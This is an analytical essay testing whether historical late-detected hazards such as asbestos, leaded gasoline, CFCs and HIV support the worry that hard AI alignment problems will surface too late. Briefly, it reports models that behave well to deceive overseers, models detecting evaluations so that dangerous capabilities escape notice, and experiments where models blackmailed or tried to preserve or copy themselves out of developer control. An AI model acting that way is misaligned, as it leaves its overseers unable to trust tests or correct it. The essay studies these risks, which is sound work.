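# Historical hazards that stayed hidden until late, and what they imply for detecting hard AI alignment problems

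## The argument from hidden hazards to AI

Some hazards give weak or misleading signs until much of their harm is unavoidable. Industry, the atmosphere and the financial system have all produced examples in roughly the last century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have taken these examples as a warning that the worst flaws in advanced AI systems might also stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. The question is whether the history supports that conclusion.

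Four cases can test the argument. Builders and manufacturers used asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral, for decades, but breathing in its dust causes cancers that appear long afterward. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly but spread a nerve poison through the air. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until scientists found that they deplete the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and households piled up debt while markets looked unusually calm.

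### What alignment is, and why people disagree about its difficulty

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The second half is the hard part because of how these systems are made. Developers train a network on a very large number of examples, score what it produces, and let an automatic procedure adjust it until the scores improve, rather than writing its behavior line by line. *Risk Amplifiers*, a chapter of the textbook by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), contrasts this with how engineers assemble a plane from parts they have already tested. Developers can steer the training, but they have little control over what the network learns and little understanding of it afterwards. A system with good scores may have learned what they wanted, or it may have learned something else that earns the same scores while its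 outputs are being scored.

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work and the strength of the techniques needed to align very capable AI systems. Experts disagree widely about it. CeSIA contrasts Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who does not see safety as an immediate concern, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who thinks AI development has outpaced anyone's ability to make AI safe.

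Much of this dispute is about trial and error. Engineers normally build something, watch what goes wrong, and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity probably survives if this process works for AI, so the dangerous possibilities are the ones in which it fails. Wentworth mentions two that people in the field already discuss: a sudden jump in capability, after which the first design has to be right, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. The essay is mostly about more ordinary failures, in which people do not see the problem or do not know what to look for.

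Two people can agree about the technical work and still disagree about the danger because they expect a different number of attempts. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a 2026 forum post, uses the example of an inventor building a steam-powered vehicle. It supposes that aligning AI is no harder than this, but that any mistake kills the inventor. The inventor can learn from earlier steam pumps but has never heard of brakes, and has to get the vehicle right the first time. On this view, even moderate difficulty is enough for disaster. The argument assumes that one failure ends everything, so a reader who expects a series of smaller, survivable failures first has no reason to accept it.

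In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares studying current AI to doing medical research only on lab mice when the eventual patients are human. Researchers do learn a good deal about humans from mice. People guess at how much today's models reveal about far more capable ones, and their estimates of alignment difficulty depend on those guesses.

### Hazards, latency and warnings

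A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet. Its severity is the total harm it causes if nobody intervenes. Its visibility is how likely observers are to detect it at a given stage with the instruments of the time. Visibility can change while the hazard stays the same. For example, asbestos dust was as deadly in 1900 as in 1980, but by 1980 doctors knew what to look for.

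Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm. It matters because exposure usually continues in the meantime. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects case studies on fourteen hazards. In its preface, the agency's director describes the latent periods of asbestos and CFCs as so long that "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences were in place before anyone could have ended the exposure. These consequences are committed harm, meaning harm that past exposure will cause even if all exposure stops today.

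A baseline is the unexposed or normal state against which people measure a change. Doctors can recognize a body temperature of 39 degrees Celsius as a fever only because they know the normal temperature of healthy people. Where nobody has a record of the normal state, people can get an accurate reading from an instrument and not realize that it is abnormal.

Writers on technology policy have several terms for events that raise concern, and use them inconsistently. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, notes this inconsistency and collects the definitions. Three of the terms need to be distinguished.

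- A **warning sign** is an observation that should raise concern about a hazard, whether or not harm has occurred. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 is an example: the measured loss of ozone was reason enough for concern, whatever number of skin cancers followed.
- A **warning shot** is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that raises concern about worse to come. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 killed about 30 people within three months, and European opinion then turned sharply against nuclear power. (One definition in the collection keeps the term for global catastrophes, which would leave Chernobyl out.)
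- A **fire alarm**, in a sense that Yudkowsky introduced in 2017, creates common knowledge "that action is now due and socially acceptable". The plain example is the bell in an office building. People who smell smoke often wait to see whether their colleagues react, and the bell lets everyone leave at once without looking foolish.

Smoke is evidence of a fire before any alarm rings, so an absence of fire alarms does not prove an absence of warning signs. The amount of harm also does not determine how strongly people react. AI Impacts rates the harm from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as too small to measure, which makes the accident a warning sign but hardly a warning shot. It nonetheless reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way, and no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades.

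### Who has compared AI with hidden hazards

An early version of the argument came from medicine. *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared AI to asbestos at a Harvard conference in 2019. He said that AI is everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and that it may have latent bad effects that people regret when it is too hard to remove. He repeated the comparison in a 2020 article, which the Berkman Klein Center (2020) excerpts, and pointed out how easily image software goes wrong. After MIT students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, Google's program identified it as guacamole. Zittrain was concerned about unreliable tools spreading through health care and did not discuss alignment.

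Wentworth applied the comparison to AI alignment, calling leaded gasoline a "decent historical analogue" to a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for their garage. The generator works as promised, but the person never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing whether it produces power won't lead them to ask. Leaded gasoline also worked as intended, and its problems were not obvious and took a long time to appear. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale to find them, which is in effect what happened when the public was exposed to it.

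Wentworth anticipates the objection that anything capable of driving humanity extinct would surely be more obvious than lead, since dead bodies draw attention. Wentworth replies that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and that a stronger agent with such effects could damage a society's ability to cope long before the deaths began, even if the final cause of death was obvious. Wentworth offers this as a possibility, not a highly probable one. It shows that a severe hazard can be hard to notice, but one example cannot show whether severe hazards usually are.

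*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that "It often takes years to discover severe flaws or risks" and gives a longer list of examples: lead, asbestos, radium, tobacco, CFCs, thalidomide (a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects) and, more tentatively, social media. It also includes an example from AI: KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, turned out to have a flaw that let human amateurs beat it consistently.

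Hendrycks and his co-authors claim only that severe flaws often take years to find, though some readers may infer that the most severe flaws take the longest. They recommend expert testing and slow rollouts, so that flaws come to light before a technology reaches most people. This assumes that a few years of limited use will reveal the flaws, but a rollout would have to be very slow to reveal a hazard with the latency of asbestos.

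CeSIA draws on the same literature under the heading "Flaws are hard to discover", citing lead, CFCs, asbestos, tobacco and social media, and also favors slow, heavily tested rollouts. But one of its AI examples is a serious flaw that was found within a night. While training the language model GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the process pushed the model toward the worst output it could find. The researchers were asleep at the time, but they noticed the error once training had finished because the text was so plainly bad.

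None of these lists includes the 2008 financial crisis. It belongs with the other hazards because the signs people watched were reassuring while the risk grew.

Other authors use some of the same history to make different points. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change as cases in which industries spread doubt and called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that waiting for proof neglects harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, it had flown nine successful missions, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings they had. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also compares CFCs with AI, but in discussing the environmental side effects of data centers.

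Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related but different argument. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they give the example of the tourist submersible Titan. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, its sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The instruments had picked up the problem, but the company had no theory of carbon-fiber hulls that it could use to judge which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position. If they are right, better visibility alone would not help much.

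### The argument in four premises

Those who compare AI with hidden hazards mostly do so in a paragraph or two, and leave the steps implicit. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. In known cases, the most dangerous hazards were the least visible until late.
2. This was no coincidence, because severity, or whatever caused it, weakened the signs.
3. Harder alignment problems likewise give fewer early signs.
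4. Late signs leave too little time to respond.

The conclusion is that people will detect hard alignment problems too late.

The conclusion depends directly on premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 and 2 use history to support premise 3, so if the historical pattern didn't hold, the argument would be weaker but not refuted, because hard alignment problems might still stay hidden for reasons specific to AI.

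Premise 1 needs to specify whom a hazard must be visible to. The European Environment Agency preface says that nobody "knew about" the hazards of asbestos and CFCs until it was too late to stop irreversible effects. It also dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar one about CFCs to 1974. Both statements can be true if a few specialists knew of the warnings but most people did not. But the preface also says that governments ignored even the "loud and late" warnings, and suggests that missing political will mattered more than missing information. Leaded gasoline raises the same doubt. According to William Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history*, refinery workers were dying in 1924, and fifty years passed before scientific, court and regulatory challenges had any influence. A case where people saw the hazard and did nothing counts against premise 1, however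 bad the outcome.

Premise 2 would allow the pattern to carry over to a new technology. If the worst hazards of the past were hidden by chance, nothing follows about AI. But if something made them both worse and harder to see, we can ask whether AI has anything similar. A long latency has both effects when people keep adding exposure because they see no harm.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models more often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Wentworth also worries that training can teach a system to hide its problems. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also finds test results less trustworthy than before, lists possible early warnings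 from controlled experiments, including blackmail and attempts by models to preserve themselves or copy themselves out of a developer's control. However, premise 3 requires harder problems to give fewer signs than easier ones, and a list of signs does not show whether harder or easier problems produced them.

Premise 4 is close to what CeSIA presents as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know its effects. By the time they do, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and acting late can leave society exposed. A late response can still help. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs, in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole,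 though by then much harm could no longer be prevented. Whether a response comes too late depends on how fast the hazard grows and how long the remedy takes, and both are in dispute for AI. Fewer early signs may also be enough if somebody recognizes one and has the authority to act on it.

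## Three ways severity and invisibility can go together

Premise 2 is that the worst hazards stayed hidden because of their severity, or because of whatever made them severe. The shorthand "severity concealed the signs" covers several different causal chains, and only some of them would support a prediction about AI.

### What causes what

Sometimes severity weakens the signs. A fire can burn through the wiring of the alarm meant to detect it, and a bigger fire does so sooner. Wentworth suggests a similar effect for a poison like lead but stronger, which could damage a society's ability to cope before the deaths began. If alignment worked this way, harder problems would give fewer signs because they were harder, as premise 3 requires.

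A hazard can also do great harm because nobody notices it. Suppose a house has two identical leaks, one under the sink and one behind a wall. The owner fixes the one under the sink within a day, while the other rots the floor for years. Low volatility before a financial crisis may work the same way, if calm markets encourage people to borrow more.

Severity here means the harm a hazard would do if nobody intervened, so going unnoticed does not raise it. The two leaks are equally severe but differ in how much harm they have done by the time someone intervenes. People usually rank historical disasters by the harm done, so hidden hazards would rank near the top even if severity had no effect on visibility. This is a good reason to search for hidden flaws in AI systems, but it gives us no reason to expect the hardest problems to be the best hidden.

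Finally, a third factor can make a hazard both severe and hard to detect. When everyone uses a product, it can harm more people, and no unexposed group is left for comparison. Long latency, as with asbestos, fits less well, because it adds to the harm mainly by letting exposure continue. If a laboratory test had revealed the danger at the start, people could have stopped using asbestos, and the latency would have mattered much less. To argue that alignment problems have such a shared cause, someone would have to name the factor and show that it makes these problems both harder and less visible.

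### Evidence that would separate them

All three accounts predict that hidden hazards will have done more harm, so we can't choose between the accounts just by finding that they did. Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed helps to distinguish them.

One way to test whether invisibility adds to a hazard's harm is to improve detection without changing the hazard, and see whether the harm falls. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulation in which a government adjusts its restrictions according to case counts. When the counts arrived after 2 days instead of 14, total cases fell by 80%, and the average level of restrictions fell slightly too. The simulated disease was the same in both runs, so the gain came from seeing it sooner, which also allowed the government to react more strongly.

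To test whether severity weakens a hazard's signs, researchers would vary the hazard's strength while holding its latency and the number of people exposed constant. If severity does weaken the signs, stronger versions should give weaker or later ones. With most poisons the opposite happens, since a larger dose makes people ill faster and more obviously.

To test whether severity and invisibility share a cause, such as latency or widespread use, we can compare hazards that have the same latency and are equally widespread. If the severe ones are no harder to see than the mild ones, latency or widespread use explains the link. Four historical cases cannot settle this because they differ in too many other ways.

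### The ordinary case

More severe hazards are usually easier to notice. If a caterer's chicken poisons a wedding party, forty guests fall ill the same night and the health department has a likely source by morning. A worse batch would make more of them ill, and sooner. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues) makes a similar point about epidemics. Severe or distinctive symptoms raise public awareness and make cases easier to find, while people with mild or vague symptoms may never see a doctor.

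How long a harm stays hidden depends on its kind as well as its amount. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* compares weight-loss drugs withdrawn for different reasons. The first report of harm came a median of 5.5 years after launch for drugs withdrawn because of heart damage, and 15 years for those withdrawn because of drug abuse. A heart attack is probably easier to notice than a habit that develops slowly and that patients may hide. The comparison covers only drugs whose harms somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many harms went unnoticed.

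A severe hazard can stay hidden only if something breaks the usual link between harm and its signs, such as a long delay or the lack of a comparison group.

### When detection is too late

Whether detection is late depends on how much time remains and how much time a response needs. The difference is the slack:

slack = time of irreversibility − time of detection − time a response takes

Detection is too late when slack, the warning time minus the time needed to respond, is negative. Suppose a river will flood a town at midnight and the residents need five hours to stack sandbags. If someone notices the rising water at 6 p.m., they have an hour of slack. If nobody notices until 8 p.m., the slack is minus one hour, and the town floods despite four hours of warning.

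A one-year delay before detection uses up as much spare time as a one-year delay afterwards. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured both delays for prescription drugs. The median time from a drug's launch to the first report of harm was 8 years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was another 6 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. Regulators did not act faster on drugs whose harms were reported sooner.

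Even deaths did not guarantee a quick response. An earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths and found that the first reported death came sooner after launch for newer drugs. But of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38 stayed on the market for more than two years after the first reported death. Some of this delay was reasonable, because one doctor's report of a death does not prove that the drug caused it.

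The time of irreversibility is the hardest of the three to determine, because harm rarely becomes irreversible all at once. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, for example, spread gradually among people with hemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. They depended on clotting concentrates made from donated plasma, and some donors carried the virus without symptoms. Later tests of stored blood showed that half of the patients who eventually contracted HIV already had it by mid-1982, when doctors reported the first AIDS cases in people with hemophilia, and three-quarters had it by mid-1983 (Ludlam 2026, *UK Infected Blood Inquiry*).

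For the first half of the infections, slack was negative whatever anyone did next. For the rest, it depended on how quickly people responded, and a response that took a year would still have been in time for the last quarter. Ludlam treated such patients in Edinburgh and defends their doctors against a public inquiry's findings, but the infection dates do not depend on that defense. Calling a response "too late" requires a stated threshold, such as the number of infections it is supposed to prevent.

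### How much harm is already committed

When exposure is growing and harm appears after a delay, the visible harm reflects an earlier, smaller exposure. To calculate how much smaller, suppose exposure grows at a steady rate *g* per year and each unit of exposure causes one unit of harm exactly *L* years later.

- Exposure in year *t* is E(t) = E₀e^(gt).
- The harm that appears in year *t* comes from the exposure *L* years before, so H(t) = E₀e^(g(t−L)).
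- Dividing the first by the second gives E(t)/H(t) = e^(gL).

This year's exposure will later cause e^(gL) times as much harm as becomes visible this year. If the growth has gone on long enough, all the harm caused so far, seen and unseen, is also e^(gL) times the harm seen. The harm still to appear is therefore e^(gL) − 1 times the harm already seen.

If exposure grows 5% a year and the latency is 30 years, the ratio is e^1.5, or about 4.5. If 1,000 people have fallen ill, about 3,500 more will because of past exposure. If exposure doubles every year and the latency is 10 years, the ratio is 2^10, or about 1,000. The hidden share depends on how many times exposure doubles during the latency period, so it is larger for the second hazard despite the much shorter latency.

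The same arithmetic applies over days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days in early 2020, before strong restrictions. A new restriction typically took at least nine days to affect the counts, long enough for three doublings. A government that wanted to keep daily cases below a limit therefore had to act by the time they reached an eighth of it. Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delay were more useful for deciding when to act than a precise estimate of how many people each patient infects.

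The formula assumes that everyone has the same latency, which is rarely true. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, applied the same algebra to the interval between one infection and the next. They proved that, in a growing epidemic, a fixed interval gives the highest possible ratio for a given average interval. If latencies instead follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the ratio is only 1 + gL, which reduces 4.5 to 2.5 and 1,000 to about 8 in the two examples. A few people who fall ill unusually fast can therefore give much more warning than the average latency suggests, provided someone recognizes what made them ill.

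The formula also assumes steady growth, and no exposure can double every year for long. *L* years after exposure levels off, the harm appearing each year catches up with the harm committed that year, and the yearly ratio falls to 1. The formula assumes too that every unit of exposure does equal harm, that nobody finds a treatment during the latent period, and that people attribute the harm to its cause as soon as it appears. A treatment would make the committed harm smaller than the formula predicts, while misdiagnosis would make the visible harm smaller and so the true ratio higher.

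A further difficulty with a new hazard is that nobody knows *L* until some of the harm has appeared. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* describes a method epidemiologists later used to run the calculation backward for AIDS. They combined the number of AIDS cases in each period with the known spread of incubation times to work out when the infections must have occurred. They could not have done this in 1981, because they had no incubation times.

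### A test on infectious disease: SARS and HIV

Epidemics are a good test of these ideas because researchers can measure both how fast an infection spreads and when its signs appear. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when health services can stop an outbreak by isolating people with symptoms, without a vaccine or treatment. The answer depends mainly on two numbers. The reproduction number, R₀, is how many people one patient infects on average when nobody is immune. The other, θ (theta), is the share of transmission that comes from people who have not yet developed symptoms or never will.

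Suppose every patient goes into perfect isolation the moment symptoms begin. By then, each has infected R₀ × θ others on average. If that product is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Isolation alone can therefore work only when θ is below 1/R₀. Fraser and colleagues estimated R₀ and θ for four viruses, and the last column gives their product.

| Infection | R₀ | θ | Infected by each patient before isolation (R₀ × θ) |
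|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | under 20% | under 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | up to about 10 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | 0.8 to about 5 |

SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, was the easiest of the four to control. Patients carried the most virus 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before they became most infectious. Isolation could be imperfect, but not by much. If it blocks a fraction ε of the transmission that follows symptoms, each patient infects R₀(1 − ε + εθ) others. With the highest SARS estimates in the table, that is 0.8 when isolation is 90% effective but 1.3 when it is 75% effective, so the outbreak would keep growing in the second case.

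The response to SARS was not especially prompt. Detection took almost three months, but there was still time to contain the outbreak. The first known case dates to November 16, 2002, according to a timeline from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2003). China's health ministry reported the outbreak on February 11, 2003, by which time there were 305 cases. On July 5, WHO announced that all known transmission between people had stopped (US CDC, July 2003). WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

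HIV spreads less easily than smallpox, but more than 80% of its transmission (θ) happens before AIDS develops, so even perfect isolation of AIDS patients can't stop the spread whenever R₀ is above 1.25. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* uses a median of ten years from infection to an AIDS diagnosis. According to Infection Control Today's *How AIDS Conquered North America* (2016), genetic evidence places the virus in New York City by about 1970, eleven years before anyone described the disease.

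Once people became ill, doctors noticed quickly. Curran and Jaffe recount in *AIDS* that the first published report, in 1981, described just five men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia. Staff at CDC, the only US supplier of a drug for that pneumonia, were already concerned because doctors had begun requesting it for patients with no known immune problem. The disease's severity and strangeness made it easier to notice, as they ordinarily do, but only about a decade after the virus arrived.

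By the end of 1981, doctors had reported 159 AIDS cases in the United States. Later tests of stored blood from a group of 7,000 gay men in San Francisco showed that 30% of them already had HIV when the group's first AIDS cases appeared that year. Curran and Jaffe note that applying this rate to the whole country would give as many as 200,000 to 300,000 infected gay men. The true figure was probably much lower, since San Francisco was not typical. In *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections*, Bosh, Hall and colleagues estimated that there were 20,000 new US infections in 1981, rising to 130,400 a year in 1984 and 1985. By that estimate, new infections in 1981 alone outnumbered all reported cases by more than 120 to 1.

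The formula gives a ratio of the same order of magnitude. Bosh and colleagues estimate a rise equivalent to a doubling about every 15 months, so a fixed latency of ten years would include nearly eight doublings and give a ratio of about 200. This check is rough because their early figures are averages over several years and real incubation times vary widely.

Of the three accounts, a shared cause fits HIV best. The long infectious period without symptoms both hid the epidemic and gave each infected person years to pass on the virus. The severity of AIDS did not hide the epidemic. By 2025, 92 million people had acquired HIV and 44.2 million had died of AIDS-related illnesses, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics*.

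SARS and HIV differ in many other ways, including how they spread. COVID-19 is a closer comparison for SARS because the two diseases come from related coronaviruses. Thompson and colleagues name transmission by people without symptoms as a key reason why COVID-19 is still circulating and SARS is not. SARS killed almost a tenth of its known patients, a far higher share than COVID-19 did. Yet COVID-19 killed millions of people and did much more harm in total, partly because so many of those spreading it did not feel ill.

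The rule about θ and R₀ is a simplification. Fraser and colleagues assume that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else. Any delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a higher θ. Tracing and quarantining patients' contacts can contain some outbreaks that isolation alone cannot, and Fraser and colleagues predict that this would be true of smallpox. Thompson and colleagues add that a fast infection leaves less time to act than a slow one with the same θ and R₀.

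Fraser and colleagues point out that contact tracers can estimate R₀ and θ from the first few hundred people infected, early enough to choose the right response. That works when those people soon fall ill, but the first few hundred Americans with HIV mostly felt well, and no test for the virus existed.

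## Asbestos: harm that appears decades after exposure

Asbestos minerals split into fine, flexible fibers. When people breathe in the dust, some of the fibers lodge deep in the lungs and can cause three diseases.

Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs. In *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, Merewether and Price (1930) compared the scar tissue to a spider's web that spreads between the air cells and slowly tightens. Lungs have a large reserve of tissue, so workers notice shortness of breath only after the scarring has used it up. The disease then advances faster.

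The other two diseases are cancers. Asbestos raises the risk of ordinary lung cancer, and *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh et al., 2019) notes that no feature of a tumor clearly shows whether asbestos contributed to it. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is very rare in people who have not breathed asbestos, and smoking does not cause it.

Asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma all take a long time to appear. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman analyzed 2,271 deaths among 17,800 North American insulation workers between 1967 and 1976 in *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*. They found little increase in deaths from cancer or asbestosis until 15 to 19 years after people started the job. Lung cancer peaked at 30 to 35 years and asbestosis at 40 to 45. Mesothelioma reached its highest rate later than lung cancer and, unlike the other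 two, did not decline afterward.

The diseases also differ in how much dust it takes to cause them. Merewether and Price thought widespread scarring required a minimum amount. Klebe and colleagues describe a lung cancer risk that rises almost in proportion to the total dose, with no clear safe level. The risk of mesothelioma rises more steeply with dose, and fairly light exposure can cause it.

### What factory inspectors knew by 1930

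Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave the first official warning about asbestos in 1898. Her report, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to its case studies, described the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of the dust under a microscope and called its effects on people harmful. In 1906 a doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with badly scarred lungs.

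Regan (1971), in *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis*, reports that the Home Office studied 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911 and found no evidence of a serious hazard. But the industry had begun its rapid growth only about ten years earlier, so few workers could have breathed the dust for long. There was no full inquiry until 1928, when an asbestos worker entered hospital with severe lung scarring and doctors could rule out tuberculosis and other dusts as the cause.

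Merewether, a medical inspector, and Price, an engineer, carried out that inquiry. They estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in nearly pure asbestos dust, and Merewether examined 363 of them. Since long service was rare, he chose a high share of the longest-serving workers.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
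| 5 to 9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10 to 14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15 to 19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

About a quarter of the sample had asbestosis. After correcting for the overrepresentation of long-serving workers, Merewether and Price put the rate in these parts of the industry at just under one in eight overall, and just under one in three among people with at least five years' service. They recommended dust control and regular medical examinations, and expected the disease to fall greatly within about a decade, after a temporary rise from damage that past dust had already done.

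They also asked why nobody had recognized the disease sooner. The industry was young and small, the symptoms came on gradually and resembled tuberculosis, and sick workers tended to leave. *Too little too late*, a history of the regulations that followed in 1931, adds an explanation from a 1928 report by John Bridge, the senior medical inspector of factories. Inspectors had already pressed some factories to enclose or ventilate dusty machines, which must have reduced the number of early cases. This partial protection may have made the remaining danger harder to notice.

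### How the cancers came to light

Doctors in the United States first suggested a link between asbestosis and lung cancer in 1935. By 1938 two German researchers thought that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and in 1943 the German government made having both diseases grounds for compensation. In Britain, Merewether reported in 1949 that 31 (13%) of 235 people who had died with asbestosis also had lung cancer. The figure was 1.3% among people with silicosis, a similar scarring caused by silica dust. Klebe and colleagues recount this early work.

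Critics objected that doctors were more likely to perform autopsies on unusual cases, which would exaggerate the share with cancer. The epidemiologist Richard Doll avoided that problem in 1955 by following a defined group, 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Of these men, 39 died, compared with 15.4 expected from national death rates, and 11 died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. All 11 also had asbestosis, so a reader could still think that the cancer threatened only people with heavy exposure.

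Evidence on mesothelioma soon made that view untenable. In *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960) described 33 patients they had seen in South Africa over four years. Pathologists had found no other case among 10,000 lungs examined at a Johannesburg center. Few of the patients were miners when they fell ill. They included housewives, farmers, cattle herders and an insurance agent, and the researchers found the connection to asbestos only when they asked where each person had lived and worked decades earlier. Most had grown up or lived near crocidolite (blue asbestos) mines, and some had played on the waste dumps as children. One, an accountant, had left the mining district at age 7 and died at 35.

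Wagner and colleagues called their pathological evidence inconclusive because they could confirm asbestosis in only eight patients. But four of the 33 patients had handled asbestos in industry and had apparently never been to the mining district, which made it less likely that something else in the district had caused the disease. Newhouse and Thompson (1965) then compared 76 mesothelioma patients in London with 76 other patients. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the others.

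*Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) studied insulation workers in New York, whose exposure was relatively light and intermittent. It traced the 632 men on two union membership lists at the end of 1942 through 1962, whatever work they did later, and counted only deaths that occurred 20 years or more after a man's first exposure. The expected figures below come from death rates among white American men of the same ages.

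| Period | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from lung or pleural cancer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1947 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–1952 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–1957 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–1962 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

Forty-five men died of cancer of the lung or its lining, 6.8 times the expected number. Three of the 45 had mesothelioma, and a fourth man had it in the abdomen. Selikoff and colleagues did not know the dead men's smoking habits, but they estimated that even if every one of them had smoked a pack a day, the lung cancer rate would have been only about 3.4 times the national average.

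### Why the studies understated the harm

If a study of the New York insulators had stopped after ten years and looked only at total deaths, their work would have seemed harmless. In that time 82 of the men died, fewer than the 90 or so expected, because all of them had been fit enough to work in 1942, while the general population included people who were already seriously ill. This advantage wore off within a decade, just as more of the men were dying of cancer.

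*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes an American survey of naval shipyards during the Second World War, in which researchers found just three cases of asbestosis among workers who covered pipes. They concluded that the job was safe if dust stayed below a recommended limit. But most of the workers surveyed had less than five years' exposure, and in 1930 Merewether and Price had found no definite cases among workers exposed for so short a time. The low count was therefore almost no evidence of safety.

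Studies also missed people who had left their jobs. All but one of Merewether's 363 subjects were at work on the day of the examination, although the inspectors heard of former workers who were ill at home or in sanatoriums. Selikoff and colleagues included insulators who quit after 1942, but their lists omitted those who had died or left the union earlier. Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, knew how many patients they had but not how many people had breathed the dust, so they could not calculate a rate. They had also examined the lungs of 20 miners from the same district and found no mesotheliomas, and suggested that too little time might have passed for the disease to develop.

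Asbestosis hid some of the cancer because, in the dustiest jobs, it could kill workers about 13 years after they started, long before lung cancer usually appears. Cleaner factories could therefore have more cancer deaths even though each surviving worker's cancer risk was lower. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers in a dusty factory die early of asbestosis and 25% of the other 40 later develop lung cancer, giving 10 cases. If better ventilation cuts the early deaths to 10 and the cancer risk among the 90 survivors to 20%, there will be 18 cases.

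British records fit this account. By 1955 factory inspectors had recorded 365 deaths with asbestosis, and 65 of those people had cancer of the lung or its lining. If that total includes Merewether's earlier 235, then 34 of the 130 later deaths (26%) involved cancer, twice the earlier share. Smoking had also become more common and diagnosis had probably improved, so longer survival may explain only part of the rise. Doll found that the cancer risk was lower for men who had spent less time in the old dusty conditions, so the rising share did not mean that cleaner factories were more dangerous.

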